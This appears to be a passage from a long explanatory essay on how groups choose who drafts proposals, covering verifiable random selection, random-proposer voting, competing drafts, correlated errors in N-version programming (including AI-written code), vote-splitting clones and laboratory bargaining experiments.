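| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 90 | 70 | 70 |

The average of the last column is also 64. Here, announcing the next drafter makes the outcome more variable without favoring the current drafter overall, and if the median member is next, the current drafter loses all power. So a published rota seems much less dangerous for a group settling on a voting age than for one dividing a grant.

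### A late draw that anyone can check

A published rota has the practical advantage that anyone can check whether the group followed it. If the chair instead picks each drafter after the vote and gives no hint beforehand, members can't predict who will be next, but they also can't tell an honest choice from a favor. Ali and colleagues accept the usual view that opaque procedures invite corruption, and present their result as a drawback of transparency to weigh against that risk. Secrecy may also fail to limit the drafter's power, because if enough members privately learn that they won't be next, there is again an equilibrium in which the drafter takes everything. A chair who quietly tips people off can therefore leave the group with both a dominant drafter and a selection it can't check.

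What the group needs is a choice that nobody can know before the vote and everybody can verify after it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a procedure that comes close. Each year it picks ten voting members of its nominations committee at random from a pool of volunteers, around 100 at the time of Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*. That document, also known as RFC 3797, sets out the steps:

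1. The administrator publishes a numbered list of the eligible volunteers, early enough to settle disputes about who belongs on it.
2. She publishes the exact calculation and names the future public events that will supply the random numbers, preferably government-run lotteries.
3. After those events, anyone can put the winning numbers together in the agreed order and run them through a hash function, which turns any string of characters into a large, unpredictable number.
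4. Dividing that number by the size of the pool leaves a remainder, and the remainder plus one is the position of the first person chosen. The next pick uses a fresh hash and a pool that is one smaller.

Eastlake's worked example has 25 volunteers, and the first hash leaves a remainder of 16, which selects number 17 on the list. The administrator makes no decision at that point, and anyone can check the result by repeating the calculation.

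The residents' association could easily adapt this. It would number its five members and agree, before voting on Thursday, that if the text fails, Friday's lottery numbers will pick the next drafter. At the time of the vote, each member would have a one-in-five chance of drafting next.

The timing of the draw matters more than its mathematics. The procedure can put the whole pool in order, so that alternates are ready if someone drops out. If a group used this list for its next five drafters, the rota would be fair, but everyone would know the drafters in advance. To prevent this, the group has to draw again with new lottery numbers after every failed vote. Eastlake (2024), a draft revision of the document, includes an optional extension that keeps later selections unpredictable when a group makes several.

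Even then, the random sources can cause problems. Eastlake reports that stock prices and trading volumes have caused trouble because of suspended trading, mergers and changes in rounding. When it is unclear which number to use, the administrator has to make a reasonable choice, and people have to trust her. The last source also has to supply much of the randomness. Otherwise, someone with a little influence over it could work out which result favors her and push for that one.

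Disputes about who belongs in the pool are harder. Eastlake advises leaving doubtful names on the list, never renumbering it, and skipping anyone who turns out to be ineligible, so that a late objection doesn't change every selection. But the draw can only show that the choice among the listed names was fair. If one faction has packed the list, a fair draw will still keep picking its members.

Checking the calculation also takes time, and Eastlake suggests allowing a week or so. An annual committee can wait that long, but a group that redraws after every rejection would either lose a week each time or let the new drafter start work while others could still challenge her selection.

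## Random drafters who revise one another's text

In most of the procedures described so far, a text that passes is final. A group can instead leave it open, so that the next drafter may try to replace it. In *Voting with Random Proposers*, Hans Gersbach and Kremena Valkanova work out what happens when a group chooses a position on a scale this way. The August 2026 version sets out these steps:

1. The group announces a fixed number of rounds, T, which is at least two.
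2. In each round, a lottery picks a member, who offers a text.
3. Everyone votes between her text and the winner of the previous round. In the first round, her text runs against the reversion.
4. The winner of round T takes effect.

An early drafter can't guarantee that a text she likes will last. She can only try to change the reversion, which is the text that stands if the next proposal fails, and she doesn't know who will make that proposal. Gersbach and Valkanova show that her best choice is usually the median position, even if her own position is far from it. Once the median text is the reversion, no later drafter can find a majority to replace it.

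### Writing the median as insurance

Suppose members' positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the median is 0.5. A member's loss is the square of her distance from the result, so a result 0.4 away is four times as bad as one 0.2 away. There are two rounds, the reversion is 0, and the lottery picks the member at 0 to draft first.

If the first drafter writes 0.5, it wins both votes and she loses 0.5², or 0.25. If she writes 0, the last drafter can pass any text, since the median member likes every position on the scale at least as much as 0. The last drafter would write her own position, so the result is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The first drafter's expected loss is then the average of x² over that range, which is 1/3.

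The average result is 0.5 in both cases, but she dislikes large misses enough to write 0.5 and avoid the risk of a result such as 0.9.

She can't limit the risk to results on her own side, because the texts that can pass reach equally far on both sides of the median. A drafter who leaves 0.1 on the table lets the next one go as high as 0.9. Drafters with milder views face the same problem:

| First drafter's position | Her loss if she writes 0.5 | Her expected loss if she writes her own position |
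|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.160 | 0.235 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.019 |

If the reversion is 0.3, a second round reduces the expected distance between the result and the median from 0.16 to zero. With only one round, texts from 0.3 to 0.7 can pass. Four in ten drafters have a position in that range and write that position into the text, so the result is on average 0.1 from the median. With the other six in ten, the result is 0.3 or 0.7, which is 0.2 from the median.

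The drafters have to look ahead for this to work, but the voters don't. If the drafters follow the strategy in the paper, each round has the same winner whether voters choose the text they like better now or the one that leads to a better final result.

### Groups that lean to one side

If most members sit near one end of the scale, a member at the other end may prefer to gamble. In a group where the share of members below any position x is x³, the median is about 0.79. The member at 0 loses 0.63 if the result is the median, but only 0.60 on average if she leaves the text at 0 and lets the last drafter decide. The median is already so far from her that avoiding a worse result isn't worth giving up the chance of a better one.

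By the paper's formula, members below about 0.35, who make up about 4 percent of the group, would gamble in this way, but only if the current text is also below 0.35. Otherwise their own text would lose. Even when the reversion is extreme, the group therefore reaches the median about 96 percent of the time in two rounds and 99.8 percent in three.

The result can miss the median only if every drafter before the last one comes from the extreme tail. That tail never holds more than half the group, so the chance of reaching the median is at least

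1 − (1/2)^(T−1).

This gives 50 percent for two rounds, 75 percent for three and just over 96.8 percent for six. The bound holds for any distribution of views that meets the paper's conditions, which rule out groups whose views are very lopsided relative to their spread.

Two rounds are always enough if the mean and median are close together, or if either the reversion or the first drafter lies outside the tail. *Voting with Random Proposers* had the subtitle "Two Rounds Suffice" when it first appeared in October 2024, but the subtitle is now "Two Rounds May Suffice."

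### The last drafter

The last drafter has no successor, so she drafts as she would in a single vote, limited only by the text she inherits. If an earlier drafter misjudges the median and leaves a text at 0.4, the last drafter can move it as high as 0.6, and the expected distance from the median is 0.09.

If the meeting ends early, the first drafter may be the last. Suppose the reversion is 0.3 and the member at 0.9 drafts first. If she writes 0.5, she loses 0.16 for certain. If she writes 0.7, she loses 0.04 if the meeting ends after her round and 0.19 on average if it doesn't. She does better with 0.7 if the chance of an early end is above about 20 percent. The group should therefore make sure it can finish the rounds it announced.

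When positions lie on a single scale, the group may not need a lottery. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2004), in *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making*, studied groups that revise a text in an order everyone knows beforehand. If a majority of members get a turn, the final result is always the Condorcet winner, the text that would beat any other in a straight majority vote. On a single scale, this is the median position. Most members prefer it to whatever the group might otherwise choose, so at least one of the drafters does too, and she can propose it.

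In a group of five, three different drafters are enough. A published rota is harmless here, although it lets the first drafter take all the money when a group is dividing money and stops at the first text to pass. Because a published rota tells members who will draft next, the result also doesn't depend on how they feel about risk.

### Where the insurance argument is weak

With a lottery, a drafter's choice depends heavily on her attitude to risk. If losses grew in proportion to distance, the member at 0 in the evenly spread group would expect to lose 0.5 whether she wrote 0 or the median. If they grew with the square root of distance, she would lose 0.71 with the median and expect to lose 0.67 with 0, so she would take the gamble and write 0. Losses may grow this way for someone who thinks every result far from her own position is about equally bad. Uncompromising factions, the drafters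 a group most wants to restrain, are likely to feel this way.

Gersbach and Valkanova note that the flatter the loss, the more symmetric the group has to be. If the loss is proportional to distance, the mean and median must coincide. In the playground example, members care only about distance, but the mean and median differ. The member at 90 does better to let the reversion of 30 stand, which leaves her at an expected distance of 38 from the result, than to write 50, which leaves her at an expected distance of 40.

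The drafter also has to know where the median is. If she doesn't, Gersbach and Valkanova expect her to aim for her best estimate of it. Each draft and vote would then reveal something about the group's views, and reaching the median could take more rounds. They suggest that drafts would still move towards the median, but they leave the proof to later work.

The model also assumes infinitely many members, so nobody drafts twice and no single vote changes the outcome. In a group of five, the first drafter has a one-in-five chance of also being the second, which makes proposing an extreme text less risky for her. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to a small residents' association, and fits a large assembly better.

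One use Gersbach and Valkanova propose is in citizens' assemblies. Two randomly chosen groups of citizens would develop proposals, and the assembly would vote on these and send the winner to the next decision-making body, such as a city council. A group is likely to draft more moderately than an individual. If positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, one randomly chosen member is on average 0.25 from the center, while the median of a random panel of 15 is on average about 0.10 from it.

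The insurance motive works only if the second group can see and answer the first group's text, which it can't do if both write at the same time. If the theory is right, the second group will have nothing to improve, but the assembly would still have to convene it, because the first group writes the median only because it expects a second group to follow.

### Texts that cover several issues

The argument so far assumes there is a text that no majority wants to replace, but such a text may not exist when several issues are involved. In *Iterated Majority Voting*, Airiau and Endriss studied random drafters with a fixed deadline, without assuming that the options lie on a scale. In one of their examples, three members choose among three texts, and majorities prefer C to A, A to B, and B to C. If the deadline is far enough away, the starting text stops affecting the result, but the random draw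 of drafters still decides it. The members' expected payoffs imply that C wins about 49 percent of the time, A 28 percent and B 22 percent.

Even a text that beats all the others can fail. The table below shows how three members value four texts in another of their examples. The last column gives each text's chances when the deadline is distant, as implied by the members' expected payoffs.

| Text | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Chance of being the result |
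|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| D | 6 | 2 | 3 | 24% |
| E | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0% |
| F | 3 | 0 | 6 | 12% |

The compromise would win a direct vote against any of the others. But suppose it is the current text with two rounds to go, and someone proposes F. If F passes, the result depends on the last drafter: member 1 would replace it with D, member 2 would bring back the compromise, and member 3 would keep F. Members 1 and 3 can each expect 4.33 if F passes, compared with 4 from the compromise, so they vote for F. The compromise now loses because the next drafter is uncertain.

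Airiau and Endriss also simulated groups of 100 members with random preferences over 15 texts. Under majority rule, the starting text stopped mattering in about 80 percent of cases, and the exceptions seem to come mostly from tied votes. With a threshold of 60 percent or more, it never stopped mattering. A supermajority rule may therefore give lasting power to whoever writes the starting text.

The problem is worse when the text gives benefits to particular members. Suppose each of five neighbors wants an improvement outside her own house. Each improvement costs every member about $100 and is worth $400 to the neighbor who wants it. If there is only one round, and no improvements are made if the proposal fails, the drafter passes a package of three improvements, one for herself and one for each of two partners. These three gain $100 each, and the other two members lose $300 each.

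Bernheim and colleagues proved that for such projects, if at least four of the neighbors draft in a known order, each revising the last winner, the result is the last drafter's project and nothing else. She gains $300 and each of the other four loses $100. Whatever text she inherits, she will include her own project and leave out those of at least two other members, whose votes she doesn't need. Those members would rather pay for one project than for several, so in earlier rounds they help her remove the rest. Giving more members a turn therefore makes the last drafter more powerful.

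Drawing the drafters by lot helps only if members learn very little in advance. Bernheim and colleagues considered a group that announces each drafter one round ahead, never picks the same person twice in a row, and knows two rounds ahead when it will stop. If the projects cost about the same, the last drafter still gets her way at least 80 percent of the time in a group of five and 99 percent in a group of 101. She can lose this power if the group names each drafter only when her round begins and stops without warning. But when the options lie on a single scale, a surprise ending would weaken the insurance motive, so a group would need to know which kind of text it was writing.

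Late draws don't protect a group that divides a new sum every year and keeps last year's division if it rejects the new proposal. In *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo*, a committee does this indefinitely, with a new drafter each year, and from the third year on every drafter takes the whole sum.

A permanent drafter can have great power over policy even when no money is involved. In a 2022 paper, Ali and colleagues studied texts that set positions on three or more issues, where members prefer texts closer to their own positions. For almost any arrangement of the members' positions, every text other than the drafter's favorite has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. With enough rounds, she can get her favorite text or one very close to it, even if the voters mostly agree with each other and her position is far from all of theirs.

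A lottery makes it unlikely that one member will get that many turns. But the last drafter can still change the text in her own favor, unless it is already her favorite. If the text concerns a single scale, an earlier drafter can prevent this by writing the median position, but with several issues no text stops every possible successor. A drafter can create this problem by adding a question that the group has already settled. Voting on one issue at a time would guard against this, though it would rule out some useful trades between issues.

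Cycles may be less common in practice than in theory. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (2014) reports that 38 of the 41 topics in a Finnish experiment had a Condorcet winner. But a Condorcet winner only beats the other proposals on the list, and a drafter can write a new one.

### Evidence from people

Gersbach and Valkanova's paper is purely theoretical, and there appears to be no published trial of their procedure with people. A classroom exercise, *Participant Instructions*, is similar. Each round, a computer draws a drafter from a committee, and members vote on her text, which is a point on a two-issue grid. If it passes, later texts must defeat it to replace it. Unlike in their procedure, the committee stops when a majority votes to end debate, so drafters don't know which round will be the last. The document gives the rules but no results.

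A trial would need to check whether drafters with extreme views write the median, and whether the group then keeps it. The group might not. Earlier experiments found that committees tend to settle on a text that no majority wants to replace, if one exists. But when Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, had committees decide repeatedly with unchanged preferences, the results moved away from such texts over time.

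## Several drafts written at the same time

A drafter who expects someone to revise her text may write it at the median to guard against revision. When two people draft at the same time, neither can revise the other's text, but a text too far from the median will lose to the rival's. On a single scale, this answers the question Romer and Rosenthal left open. Competition brings the result back to the median if the drafters want to pull the group in opposite directions and know where the median is.

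Suppose that, in the playground example, the members at 20 and 90 each submit one number. The group votes between the two, and the winner then runs against the reversion of 30. If the member at 90 writes 70, as she would if drafting alone, the member at 20 can win with 31, which is one point closer to the median member at 50, who has the deciding vote. The member at 90 would then do better with 68, the member at 20 with 33, and so on until both write 50. Neither can gain by leaving 50, because any other number would lose.

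This result comes from the study of elections. In older models, candidates only want to hold office, and they move to the median because the votes are there. Wittman (1983), in *Candidate Motivation*, gave candidates policy preferences as well as a wish to win, which makes them more like drafters. A survey by Duggan (2004), *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, credits Wittman, Calvert and Roemer with the result that two candidates who care only about policy both end up at the median if it lies between their own positions. The member at 20 therefore moves to the middle even if she doesn't enjoy winning, because her rival's text would be worse for her.

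### Drafters on the same side

Suppose the members at 70 and 90 draft instead. The member at 70 writes 70, which is exactly what she wants. To beat it, the member at 90 would have to write something lower, which she likes less. The result is 70, the same as when either of them drafts alone, so the second drafter adds nothing. (Both writing 60 would also be stable, since neither could win with a higher number while the other stayed at 60. But they have no reason to settle there, because both prefer 70.)

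A second drafter from the same side helps only if the first could otherwise get a more extreme text passed. With a reversion of 10, the member at 90 could get a text at 90 passed if she were the only drafter, but competition from the member at 70 would bring the result down to 70.

A lottery could pick two of the five members to draft at once. Eight of the ten pairs lead to 50, because they include either the median member or one member from each side. The members at 20 and 40 produce 40, and the members at 70 and 90 produce 70. On average, the result is 3 away from the median, compared with 14 when the lottery picks a single drafter. With three drafters, the result is always 50, since each side has only two members.

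### When the drafters don't know the median

When two drafters are unsure where the group's median is, they don't move their drafts all the way to the middle. Two identical drafts would not be stable, because either drafter could shift hers slightly towards her own position. If the new text wins, she is better off, and if it loses, the group adopts her rival's text, which is what she would have had anyway.

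Duggan solves an example in which the two drafters' positions are at opposite ends of the scale, their losses grow with the square of distance, and the median is equally likely to be anywhere in between. On a scale from 0 to 100, they write 25 and 75. If they know that the median is between 40 and 60, the same calculation gives about 42 and 58. The gap between the drafts disappears as the uncertainty does.

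The gap between the two drafts helps the group. If the median could be anywhere and both drafters wrote 50, the result would be 25 away from the median on average. With drafts at 25 and 75, the members can choose the closer one, and the average distance falls to 12.5, the lowest possible with two texts. In the narrower case, the average distance is 3.6, compared with 5 if both wrote 50.

Final-offer arbitration uses the same kind of competition. Two sides in a dispute each submit an offer, and an arbitrator must pick the one closer to what she considers fair. *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* finds that under most common assumptions about the arbitrator's views, the offers stay at least two standard deviations apart, even though the procedure is meant to bring the sides together. Under those assumptions, if the sides' estimate of the number she considers fair has a standard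 deviation of 5, their offers will differ by at least 10.

*Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* considers a rule that does bring the two sides' offers together, provided the distribution of the arbitrator's likely views is symmetric with a single peak. If her preferred number falls outside the two offers, she imposes it instead of picking one of them. A side that makes a moderate offer then loses nothing if the arbitrator strongly favors it, so it has less reason to make an extreme one. But the rule works by letting the arbitrator write a number of her own, which makes her a potential drafter.

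### More than one issue

When a text covers several issues, competing drafters may have no stable positions. Duggan and Fey (2004), in *Electoral Competition with Policy-Motivated Candidates*, show that with three or more issues, two candidates who care about policy almost never have a stable pair of positions. One of them can nearly always find a position that both she and a majority like better, so each has to be unpredictable. This may be less harmful than it sounds. Duggan reports that candidates who only want to win choose at random among positions that all lie in a central region, while a last drafter with no rival has much more freedom.

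Competition between AI models can work on any number of issues when a single person is choosing between them. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study a user who tries out several biased models and picks the one that serves her best. They assume that some weighted mix of the models' aims comes close to her own. In one example, a doctor consults models that each favor a different company's drugs, and the biases cancel out if all the companies take part.

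Suppose the user were doing much worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model. Any provider could then win her over by offering a perfectly aligned model. The weighted average of the providers' gains would roughly equal hers, so at least one provider would want to do this. In equilibrium, she therefore does almost as well as she would with such a model. The shortfall is at most twice the error in the mix.

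The playground example meets this condition if losses grow with the square of distance. Giving the member at 20 a weight of 4/7 and the member at 90 a weight of 3/7 reproduces the median member's preferences exactly, while no mix of the members at 70 and 90 does. But the theorem is about a single user with consistent aims, and a group voting on several issues may not behave like such a user.

### Drafters who make mistakes

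An honest drafter who aims for the median can still miss it, because she misjudges what the members want. Suppose there are k such drafters. Each one's error has variance σ² (its average squared size, if she errs equally in both directions), and any two errors have correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the drafters' average position is the sum of k variances of σ² and k(k−1) covariances of ρσ², divided by k². This simplifies to

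σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

Adding drafters shrinks only the second term. With five drafters and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.68σ², about the same as with 1.5 independent drafters. The table gives the equivalent number of independent drafters for other cases.

| Correlation between errors | 2 drafters | 5 drafters | 30 drafters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 30 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
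| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even an unlimited number of drafters with a correlation of 0.6 would be worth less than two independent ones. They would do only as well as two drafters with a correlation of 0.2.

The formula leaves out any slant that all the drafters share. If each of them tends to write a number 10 points too high, their average will also be about 10 points too high, however many drafters there are.

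A group can't average texts the way a model averages positions. If five people each write a letter about parking, the group can choose one of the letters or ask someone to merge them, but whoever merges them is then the drafter.

Unlike averaging, choosing among drafts can also partly overcome a slant that all the drafters share, but only if the drafts differ enough. The draft closest to the median wins head-to-head votes, so one good draft is enough. Suppose five drafters all lean 10 points too high, and their individual errors around that slant are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging their drafts leaves the group about 10 points from the median. The closest draft is only about 3.5 points away on average, because some drafters' individual errors will offset most of the slant. If the standard deviation is 2, the drafts are close together, and the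 best one is still nearly 8 points away on average.

Collina and colleagues averaged a language model's answers to 100 reworded versions of a prompt that asked it to judge moral scenarios or rate films. The simple average did poorly, and on films it was worse than the best single version. A weighted mix had less than half the squared error of the best version, but finding the weights required a sample of the answers it was meant to match. A group still trying to find out what its members want doesn't have those answers.

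### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Software engineers have proposed writing several separate versions of a critical program and using the output that most of them produce. This method, called N-version programming, relies on the assumption that the versions rarely fail on the same input. The classic test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

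Nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

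Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds. Using programmers from different universities didn't prevent shared faults, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that different people go wrong in the same places.

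Knight and Leveson had tested one fairly small program, and they were careful to conclude only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method still criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained of inaccurate statements about their work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. In a million tests, at least two of the 48 accepted programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed the effect of one very bad program, but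 it couldn't remove a geometrical mistake that many of the programs shared.

Voting also helps less when one model writes all the programs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among five AI-written programs gave 44 percent of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and only 24 percent when one model wrote all five.

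Unlike programmers, drafters have no reference text to compare a letter with. If five drafters misread the members in the same way, their agreement will look like confirmation.

### Deals between drafters

If both drafters submit 70, the members must choose between 70 and the reversion, just as they would with a single drafter. Competition therefore protects the group only as long as the drafters don't coordinate.

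On a single decision, the members at 20 and 90 can't agree on a move away from 50, because any move that helps one hurts the other. If they draft together regularly, they can trade. One may care mostly about the playground and the other mostly about parking, so each gives way on the question that matters less to her.

Drafters can make a deal with each other more easily when the group is dividing money. Suppose two of five members each propose a division of 100, and everyone gets 10 if the group rejects the winning proposal. If the two compete, neither has a safe proposal, because the other can always outbid her for a majority. If they cooperate, both can propose 45 for each drafter, 10 for a third member and nothing for the other two, and this passes by three votes to two.

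Either drafter could still break the deal by submitting something else. The group can make that more tempting by keeping the drafts sealed until the deadline, so the other drafter has no chance to respond.

### Near-identical drafts

Suppose 60 residents prefer a mild letter about the parking scheme and 40 prefer a harsh one. If each resident has one vote, the mild letter wins. But if someone submits a second, nearly identical mild letter, the 60 may split evenly between the two, and the harsh letter wins with 40 votes. Whoever wrote the harsh letter could submit the second mild one to split the vote.

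Voting theorists call such options clones. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) defines a set of options as clones if no voter ranks any other option between them or level with one of them. Under some ranked voting methods, such as instant-runoff voting, adding a clone can't change the result in this way. But drafts by different people will seldom be exact clones, since some member will probably rank another text between them. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) examines how voting methods cope with options that are only nearly clones.

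Even when voters rank the drafts, a drafter can gain an advantage by submitting a second version of her own. Under the Borda count, a text gets one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. If the harsh drafter adds a slightly worse copy of her letter, and everyone ranks the copy just below the original, her letter beats the mild one by 140 points to 120.

### Who picks the drafters and the shortlist

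Someone has to choose the drafters, and if there are many drafts, someone may also have to pick the few that members have time to read. A chair who does either can regain most or all of the power that parallel drafting was meant to remove.

Suppose all five members have written drafts stating their own positions, and a chair who wants the highest possible number may choose which two drafts go to a vote. She can choose 20 and 70, which looks balanced because they are on opposite sides of the median. The draft at 70 wins because it is closer to the median, and it then passes against the reversion of 30. Without writing a draft herself, the chair gets the same result the member at 90 could get as permanent drafter.

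She can do the same by appointing only the members at 70 and 90 as drafters. A rule that she must appoint three different members, and that all their drafts go to the vote, would prevent this, because any three of the five lead to 50 if the drafters know the median. The rule would not work if she could appoint outsiders, because she could find three who all want a high number.

The group can take control of the shortlist away from the chair, for example by voting on any draft that two members support. In the Habermas Machine, the model that predicts members' rankings chooses the shortlist. Adding statements from other language models would bring in more drafters, but the shortlist would still depend on that one model's predictions.

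## Laboratory bargaining experiments

Economists have run Baron and Ferejohn's game with students since the early 1990s. In the usual design, a computer puts the players into small groups, often of three or five, gives each group a sum to divide and draws the drafters at random. After each game it shuffles the players into new groups, so nobody can build a reputation. They play a dozen or more games, and the experimenter pays them their winnings from all the games or from one picked at random.

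In many of these experiments, every player writes a proposal before the random draw for drafter, and the group sees only the drafter's. That way, the experimenter learns what each player would have proposed.

Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg published a typical experiment in 2013. Groups of three divided a sum that lost a tenth of its value after each rejected proposal. In theory, the drafter keeps 70 percent, gives 30 percent to one partner and gives the third member nothing. Tremewan and Vanberg (2018) report in *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining* that the most common agreement under majority rule was 60-40-0, in 31 percent of games. Another 17 percent ended in 50-50-0, and 12 percent in a nearly equal three-way split. In most of these agreements, the drafter left one member out but gave the other more than the 30 percent needed in theory.

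### The experiments up to 2018

Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, combined the data from all the majority-rule experiments of this kind through 2018. As the theory predicts, drafters most often pay only as many partners as they need and ask for more than they offer anyone else, and most groups agree without delay. The theory predicts the amounts less accurately. In a 2020 version of the paper, Baranski and Morton fitted the model's prediction for the drafter's share to the data and found little support for it.

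Players are also slow to respond to how much they lose by waiting. Drafters should keep less when players lose little by waiting, but Baranski and Morton found this effect only after about 13 games in groups of three and 11 in groups of five, and even then the statistical evidence was modest. A committee that meets once a year would need more than a decade to get that much practice.

Communication helped the drafter, moving results closer to the theory, though the typical drafter still got less than the theory predicts. Kim explains that chatting makes it easier for the drafter to learn what a partner would accept, and that partners then settle for less. A group that talks things over before the vote to restrain its drafter may therefore strengthen the drafter instead.

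The model fails most clearly after a group rejects a draft. It assumes that members ignore earlier rounds, but real players punish the failed drafter and those who voted for her. It is unclear whether talking prevents this, because the games with communication produced only 15 usable cases.

### Punishing a failed drafter

Kim's experiment was well suited to studying whether rotation limits a drafter's power, because in his game a drafter whose text failed couldn't draft again. He had 214 students at the University of California, Irvine, play in groups of three or seven, some under majority rule and some under unanimity. The sum they were dividing shrank by a fifth after each rejection.

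In a group of three with majority rule, the drafter whose first-round proposal failed should be the cheapest partner in the second round, because she can expect little if bargaining continues. But 29 of the 35 second-round proposals that paid only one partner left her out.

The new drafters may have been unsure what the failed drafter would accept. To check, Kim ran a control game with 24 other students, in which the computer barred one member at random before anyone had made a proposal. That member was in the same weak position as a failed drafter but had done nothing to annoy the others. Players left her out of 44 percent of proposals that included only one partner, compared with 83 percent for failed drafters. Retaliation probably explains much of the difference, although 35 proposals is a small sample.

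Players gained nothing by retaliating, and often had little reason for it. In nearly two thirds of cases, the drafter whose proposal failed had offered the new drafter at least as much as she offered the third member.

If drafters expect retaliation, they may ask for less, as Baranski and Morton suggest. Retaliation could therefore restrain a drafter under any rule that has someone else draft next, including a published rota. It can't restrain the last drafter in a group that will never meet again.

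Kim's unanimity games test another explanation for drafters' modest demands, that they care about fairness. In theory, the first drafter in a three-member group gets only 20 percent and the others get 40 percent each. Drafters who balanced their own interest against fairness should therefore have asked for between 20 and 33 percent, but in the last five games they asked for an average of 35 percent. Over all the games, only 48 of 882 proposals gave the drafter less than an equal share.

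A simple habit fits these figures better than either theory or fairness. Drafters seem to start from an equal split among the people whose votes they need, then add a little for themselves:

| Group and voting rule | Theory | Equal split among those needed | What drafters asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, majority | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| 7, majority | 60% | 25% | 31% |
| 3, unanimity | 20% | 33% | 35% |
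| 7, unanimity | 20% | 14% | 16% |

The last column covers the final five games. For majority rule, it includes only proposals that paid the minimum number of partners. Kim didn't run an ordinary lottery for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much a drafter loses by having to sit out after her proposal fails.

### Announcing the next drafter

According to the theorem by Ali and colleagues, the present drafter can take everything if members know who will draft next. Agranov and colleagues tested this prediction with 195 students at Irvine and 72 at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where students have higher average scores on standardized math tests. Groups of three divided a sum by majority vote, and the sum did not shrink as bargaining continued. Each student played a given game 15 or 20 times, and the results below come from the second half, when they had some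 experience.

The main game had up to three rounds, and if all three texts failed, nobody got anything. Irvine students played three versions of it. In one, the computer announced the next drafter a round ahead. In another, it ruled out one of the three members as the next drafter. In the last, it gave no information about who would draft next.

Agranov and colleagues also designed two shorter games that require less reasoning from the players. In the three-round game, members have to work out that the last drafter can take everything. The two-round game replaces the third round with a fixed split. If the second text also fails, the member who hasn't drafted gets 90 percent and the others get 5 percent each. The one-round game removes another step. If the only text fails, one of the two members who didn't draft it gets 90 percent, and the other two members get 5 percent each. When players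 know the next drafter, the first drafter should take all or nearly all of the sum in each of these games.

| Rounds | What members know about the next drafter | Predicted share | Irvine | Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is none | 95% | 60.9% | 70.0% |
| 2 | Who it will be | 100% | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| 3 | Who it will be | 100% | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| 3 | Two candidates, including the present drafter | 92% | 44.1% | – |
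| 3 | Two candidates, not including her | 54% | 43.1% | – |
| 3 | Nothing | 67% | 41.1% | – |

The last two columns give the first drafter's average share when her text passed. In the three-round games at Irvine, her share was between 41 and 44 percent whatever the players knew, although the predictions range from 54 to 100 percent. An equal split would have given her 33 percent, so drafting first gained her roughly 8 to 11 points. The standard errors are about one point, so if announcing the next drafter had an effect anywhere near the predicted 33 points, it would have been detectable.

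Kim's control game supports the same conclusion. Two members took turns drafting while the third was barred from drafting, so everyone knew who would draft next. In theory, the first drafter could win the barred member's vote by offering her almost nothing. But drafters who chose her as a partner offered her an average of 61 of the 150 tokens, only about 6 fewer than drafters offered when they partnered with the other member.

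This weakens the case for using the theorem as a guide to ordinary groups. Among these students, drawing the drafter at the last minute gave no measurable protection compared with publishing a rota. But Caltech students played the three-round game only with an announced drafter, so it is unknown whether better players would have used advance knowledge of who would draft.

### Why longer games were more equal

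At both universities, the first drafter's share was about 20 points lower in the three-round game than in the one-round game, although the theory predicts a small rise. Agranov and colleagues attribute the drop to the longer game's complexity, which makes it harder for players to tell who is in a weak position and leads them to default to equal splits.

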